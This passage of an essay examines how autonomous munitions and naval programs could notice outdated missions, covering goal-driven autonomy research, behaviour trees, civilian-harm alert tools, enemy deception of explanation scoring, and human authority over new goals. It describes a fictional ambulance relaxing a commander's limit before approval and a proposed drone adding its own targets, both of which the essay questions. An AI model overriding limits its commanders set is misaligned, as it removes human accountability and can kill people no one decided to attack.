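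Records are less reliable about what people believed, and some of the most vivid evidence was given long after the events. House described his treatment in an affidavit in 1983 and in court in 1985, during Westmoreland's libel case against the broadcaster CBS. Archives, like accident inquiries, also can't show how often headquarters fail to notice that a measure has failed. Historians may also pay more attention to warnings that came true than to false ones in the same files.

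Little of this applies directly to the captain's 40-minute mission. Gartner's theory depends on a series of numbers, but one munition produces a single result. The pressures that delayed revision in Vietnam, such as careers and public opinion, work over months, so they can't explain why an operator takes six minutes to see a column of refugees.

The historical evidence is more useful for understanding what happens between missions. If the captain launches a munition every afternoon, he or she decides whether to launch the next one partly from reports of the last. A munition has no motive to inflate its score, such as protecting a career or pleasing someone. But if its designers programmed it to report every carrier it hits, it will count decoys as carriers, and a program that closes its daily figures at midnight can lose late reports, as the office in Saigon did.

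A bad measure at headquarters can also shape the objective before launch. If a division ranks its brigades by carriers destroyed, the captain has a reason to target carriers even after the enemy has stopped using them. The objective is then out of date at launch because of a measure division chose months earlier, and an operator watching the video cannot see that.

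## Software that checks whether a mission still makes sense

The captain's munition can't check whether the reasons for its mission still hold, so it behaves the same way whether or not the enemy company is still in its carriers. Since about 2010, researchers working with the US Navy have built programs that check some of a mission's assumptions while it is under way and switch to another goal when a check fails. Others have proposed simpler tools that warn a person instead of changing the goal.

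### How goal-driven autonomy works

Classical planning programs treat their goal as fixed. If something goes wrong, they look for another way to reach it. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), a program that can also change the goal. ARTUE controlled a ship in a simulator that the Navy uses to train officers.

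In one scenario the ship has to identify the vessels around it, and a hidden submarine attacks. Molineaux and Aha (2014), in *Learning Unknown Event Models*, set out the steps of goal-driven autonomy, which in this scenario might go as follows:

1. The program plans a series of actions and predicts what should be true after each one. After sailing to the next vessel, the ship should be beside it and undamaged.
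2. It compares the prediction with what the sensors report, and finds that the ship is damaged.
3. It searches for a history of events that fits everything observed so far. An attack by a submarine that no sensor has picked up would explain the damage.
4. A rule that people wrote beforehand links this explanation to a new goal, finding and destroying the submarine, and gives the goal a priority.
5. The program pursues whichever goal now has the highest priority. Here that is the submarine, so the other vessels have to wait.

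The third step matters most for outdated objectives. The program can make a history fit by adding an event, removing one, or changing an assumption about the starting conditions. Adding an event suits an objective that was overtaken by events after launch, while changing a starting assumption suits one that was already out of date at launch.

Suppose the munition had such a program, and one of its predictions was that carriers in use have warm engines. The decoys' cold engines would contradict that prediction in the first minute, and the program could infer that the company had never been in the carriers during the mission. If it also predicted an empty road, it could detect the refugees. It would not detect the ceasefire, because none of its predictions about the box would fail.

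### Tests in simulators and at sea

Molineaux and colleagues report that ARTUE performed well in the simulator and that every component contributed. A later program, which also revises its goals, flew four simulated fighters against four others in long-range air combat. It fought 200 battles against each opponent, and those that neither side won within 20 minutes counted as draws:

| Opponent | Battles won by the full program | Battles lost |
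|---|---|---|
| Aircraft following a script that former pilots helped to write | 165 | 5 |
| The same program with every detector of surprises off, except the one for incoming missiles | 124 | 53 |
| The same program with all five of its main parts simplified | 127 | 50 |

The second row suggests that noticing surprises helps a good deal in a fight. But it doesn't explain most of the victory over the script, because even the simplified program beat the script by 133 battles to 23. Much of the advantage probably came from trying out plans in a fast internal simulation before choosing one.

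The program also had the same aim in every battle, which was to destroy the other side and lose few aircraft. Its seven detectors covered events such as incoming missiles, low fuel and an enemy becoming easy to attack. None could detect that the battle itself was no longer wanted. The program immediately adopted any new goal a superior sent, so it would have observed a ceasefire, but only if a superior had told it about one.

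Researchers have also tried the idea at sea. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) tested a goal-driven program on an underwater vehicle. While surveying an area, the vehicle unexpectedly detected a surface vessel that might be hostile. The program could reason about this on the small computer that such vehicles carry. The tests were preliminary and covered a single invented situation.

The Navy researchers Wilson and Aha later wrote in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* that their earlier models chose one goal at a time and did not account for how changing a short-term goal would affect the whole mission. A vehicle that abandons its survey whenever a ship comes near may never finish it, even if each reaction is sensible. An enemy could exploit this by repeatedly sending a few fishing boats near the vehicle.

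### Whether planning alone would do

McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, argue that a program doesn't need a separate part for choosing goals. Their simulated warship protects four cargo ships from up to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The warship has only a list of penalties: 1 for each move, 10 if a submarine hits the warship, 40 if one sinks it, 20 if one hits a cargo ship, and 80 if one sinks a cargo ship.

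Before each move, the program imagines 30 arrangements of submarines that fit what it has observed. It plans five moves ahead in each and picks the move with the best average result. In 200 random worlds, this method did better than patrolling a fixed route or moving to protect cargo ships after an attack. The warship began to patrol without being told to. Only a version that could see every submarine did better. McKenney and Ruml did not run ARTUE itself on their grid, which is much simpler than the Navy's simulator.

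They object that most of ARTUE's reactions are hard-coded, since people write the rules that link explanations to goals. The criticism is fair, but people also write the costs in this design. Those costs are its pre-specified objective, and they can go out of date too. If the crew of a cargo ship had already escaped and left it empty, the program would still defend the ship as though losing it had a cost of 80.

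The method does have a real attraction for the decoy case, because it can weigh up the possibility that an assumption is false before any prediction fails. Suppose the munition's software imagines ten situations. In six the company is in its carriers, and in four the carriers are empty. Hitting manned carriers is worth 10, and wasting the munition on empty ones is worth −5. A strike is then worth

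0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

If a second look with a heat-sensing camera lowers the payoff by 1 and shows for certain whether the carrier is empty, looking first is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, so the munition should look. But if the programmer left out situations with empty carriers, the munition calculates that striking at once is worth 10 and looking first is worth 9, so it strikes without looking.

The method McKenney and Ruml use would get even the first case wrong, because it plans inside each imagined situation as if that situation were certainly the real one. Circling for another minute would score 6, since the calculation assumes that the truth about the carriers will be known by the next turn whatever the munition does. The munition could therefore keep circling until its time ran out. One of the alternatives they mention avoids this error by counting the value of finding out the truth.

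### What common robot programs do about an outdated mission

Many robots run on simpler software called behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions and actions. The robot repeatedly runs through the tree, checks the conditions and carries out whichever action they select. The robot can therefore react quickly to a change, but only, as one engineer told Rostamnia and colleagues in their study of behaviour trees, "if you have a branch for it".

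Given the right facts, a tree could handle a mission whose objective is already met, impossible or no longer required. One branch could end the munition's search when the camera shows three burning carriers, whoever destroyed them. Another could end it if a full sweep of the box finds no carriers. To handle an objective that is no longer required, the tree needs a branch that responds to a message, and a person has to know enough to send it.

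Rostamnia and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of how behaviour trees adapt. They found no evidence that ordinary trees can cope with outdated missions, or that any of the four main ways of improving trees helps them do so. This suggests that researchers have paid the problem little attention, but it doesn't prove that trees fail.

The surveyed practitioners were more hopeful about mission changes in general. About 64 per cent wanted to handle them inside the tree, compared with an average of 40 per cent for other kinds of change. About 74 per cent thought generating a new tree was a completely suitable response. But the survey grouped outdated missions with vague orders and conflicting goals, so the results are weak evidence about outdated missions alone.

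Generating a new tree is also easier than recognising that the old order no longer applies, which a person or another program has to do first. A language model can turn a written order into a tree, though it may misread the order and someone has to check the result. The practitioners mostly saw the tree as the part that carries out a change after some other part has worked out what to do.

### Warnings about civilians and changed scenes

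A tool that only warns people avoids some of these difficulties, because it doesn't need to determine a new mission. In 2022 the Center for Naval Analyses, part of the research organisation CNA, proposed several such uses of AI to reduce harm to civilians. One tool would detect civilians moving into the area while the operators concentrate on the target. Another would compare the scene just before a strike with the one staff used to estimate the likely harm, and warn them if the two differed.

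In the refugee case, the first tool might raise an alert at 14:13, when the munition passes over the refugees, six minutes before the operator looks back at the video. If the remaining steps still take five minutes, the abort command would arrive at 14:18 instead of 14:24. This works only if the munition has a link that can carry the alert.

The second tool's usefulness depends on which earlier picture it uses. At Minab, comparing a picture from the day of the attack with one from the month before would have shown the same school twice. Comparing it with a picture from early 2013, when the building was still part of the naval base, would have shown a new fence, three new entrances and a sports field. The tool should start from the last picture in which someone confirmed what the building was, however old that picture is, because a comparison with a more recent picture that nobody examined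 can miss the change.

These are proposals, and there is no record of how well such tools work in combat. Palantir added checks for data problems to Maven after the Minab strike, but the published accounts don't cover what the checks compare, how often they produce a warning or whether a warning has ever stopped a strike.

The Pentagon could test these checks without waiting for another war. It could hide 50 records it knows are wrong among 5,000 correct ones, then count how many of the 50 the checks catch and how many correct records they flag. Both counts matter because even good checks produce mostly false alarms when few records are wrong.

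Even if such software performed well in tests, the people who receive its warnings could still ignore them. Commanders reportedly bypassed general warnings about old data before the Minab strike. A specific warning such as "This building now has a sports field" would be much harder to dismiss than "This record is nine years old".

The armed forces could also change what happens when nobody responds. Software could keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named officer records a reason for restoring it. At Kunduz, a similar hold could have stopped the gunship from firing at coordinates on the protected list. Holds also delay attacks on valid targets, so commanders would probably accept them for hospitals and schools but not for every old record. If there were too many holds, officers might start clearing them in batches without reading them.

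### Surprises nobody described, and cues an enemy can fake

ARTUE could react to damage because its description of the world included damage. If the munition's software can't represent engine heat, cold engines can't contradict any of its predictions.

Molineaux and Aha tried to reduce this limitation with a program called FoolMeTwice, which learns from surprises. When no known event explains an observation, the program infers that an unknown one has happened, estimates when, and looks for conditions that were present each time. They illustrate this with the novel *The Princess Bride*, in which a character suddenly sinks into the ground. The program could learn that people sink when they stand on sandy ground, and then make plans that avoid it. In simulations, this learning helped the program carry out its plans significantly more efficiently.

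The program updates its model only after a scenario ends, so it can't prevent the first surprise. It can learn that sand is dangerous only if "sandy" is already among the facts it can represent. It may also be too slow. Each search for an explanation took less than ten minutes, but ten minutes is a quarter of the captain's mission. Newer computers should make the searches faster.

Current language models are a more promising way around the limit because they can work with assumptions written in ordinary sentences. Military planners already have to write their assumptions down. If the captain's staff had written "the enemy company is moving in its carriers", a model could compare that sentence with every incoming report, including a scout's message about pickup trucks at dawn, without anyone having to foresee the trucks. Someone would still have to write down the assumption, and the report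 would have to reach the model. At Minab, the analyst's remarks were in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

An enemy can also exploit the way a program chooses between explanations. FoolMeTwice looks for the explanation with the lowest score. A known event usually adds 1 to the score, while an observation that the program can't explain adds 10. This rule is reasonable when nobody is trying to deceive the program.

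If the munition's software includes the event "crew turns off the engine to save fuel" but nothing about decoys, it would easily explain the cold engines with that event and continue the attack. An enemy who can guess which events the software includes can arrange the evidence to fit a harmless one. Putting a small heater in each carrier might be even easier, because then no prediction would fail.

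The best defence against deception is to compare several signs that the enemy would have to fake separately, such as engine heat, fresh tracks in the mud and radio traffic. The software could also show the captain the next-best explanation and the evidence that would distinguish it from the first. Both measures make deception harder but don't rule it out. They are less useful against an enemy who wants the munition to stop, because a few real people on the road are enough to stop it, and the captain can't safely ignore them.

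### Who authorises a new goal

If software replaces one goal with another, a commander may be responsible for an attack they never considered. Hepworth and colleagues address this with a model based on command by intent, which they call Meaningful Human Command. People keep authority over the mission's purpose and remain accountable for it, even though the machine decides how to carry it out. Under the better-known idea of meaningful human control, an operator oversees the machine directly and can intervene.

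Their story of the robotic ambulance shows how this is meant to work. Before it leaves, the vehicle offers three routes with different risks and repeats its orders back to the commander. When its message about the detour fails to get through, the vehicle uses its own interpretation of the purpose to relax a limit the commander had set. It gets approval only after the detour has begun.

Many commanders would be glad if a human driver did the same. But the scenario is fictional, and its writers could choose a detour that turned out well. Bunker had answered "Yes and No" to whether machines can work from a commander's intent, and they use the story to revise that answer to "Yes". The story illustrates the idea, but it can't show that a real vehicle would interpret an order correctly.

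The vehicle also checks how the journey is going but never whether it is still needed. It receives the soldier's vital signs throughout, so it would have evidence if the soldier died on the way, but the commander's order doesn't require it to report a death. A field trial could stop a simulated pulse halfway through the journey and record whether the vehicle alerted anyone.

People can also exercise their authority earlier, by approving the program's rules. The Naval Research Laboratory describes a goal-driven program that asks a human expert to confirm which goals suit which situations. An officer could then approve the rule "if a submarine attacks, hunt it" before the ship sails. The approval establishes who is responsible for the rule, but it doesn't cover the program's judgment at sea about whether a submarine caused any damage it detects.

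Husain and Porter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, would give the machine much more freedom. They describe a combat drone that can add targets to its own list if it identifies a threat to the mission or finds its main targets already destroyed. It can also delete a target that is already destroyed, that policy forbids it to attack, or that has low priority and would harm the mission as a whole. They accept that it may be impossible to guarantee what a learning system will do, so they would add a separate filter to keep all the drone's actions within a hard limit. They don't test the concept, and Husain worked for an AI company.

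Adding a target should require more authority than deleting one. If the software wrongly deletes the carriers, the captain loses an attack but may be able to launch another, whereas wrongly adding a truck may kill people whom no commander decided to attack. A force could let software suspend an attack on its own but require a person to approve every new target. The American rule already partly follows this approach by requiring a weapon to stop or request a person's input when it can't stay within its limits.

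Suspending an attack can also do harm. If the company is in its carriers after all, a false alarm may let it reach the bridge. The captain can judge before launch which mistake would be worse and set the software accordingly. Beside a road that refugees may use, the munition should suspend its attack when the evidence is unclear. A ship under missile attack may need the opposite setting, because a missile could hit it while the defence system waits for confirmation.
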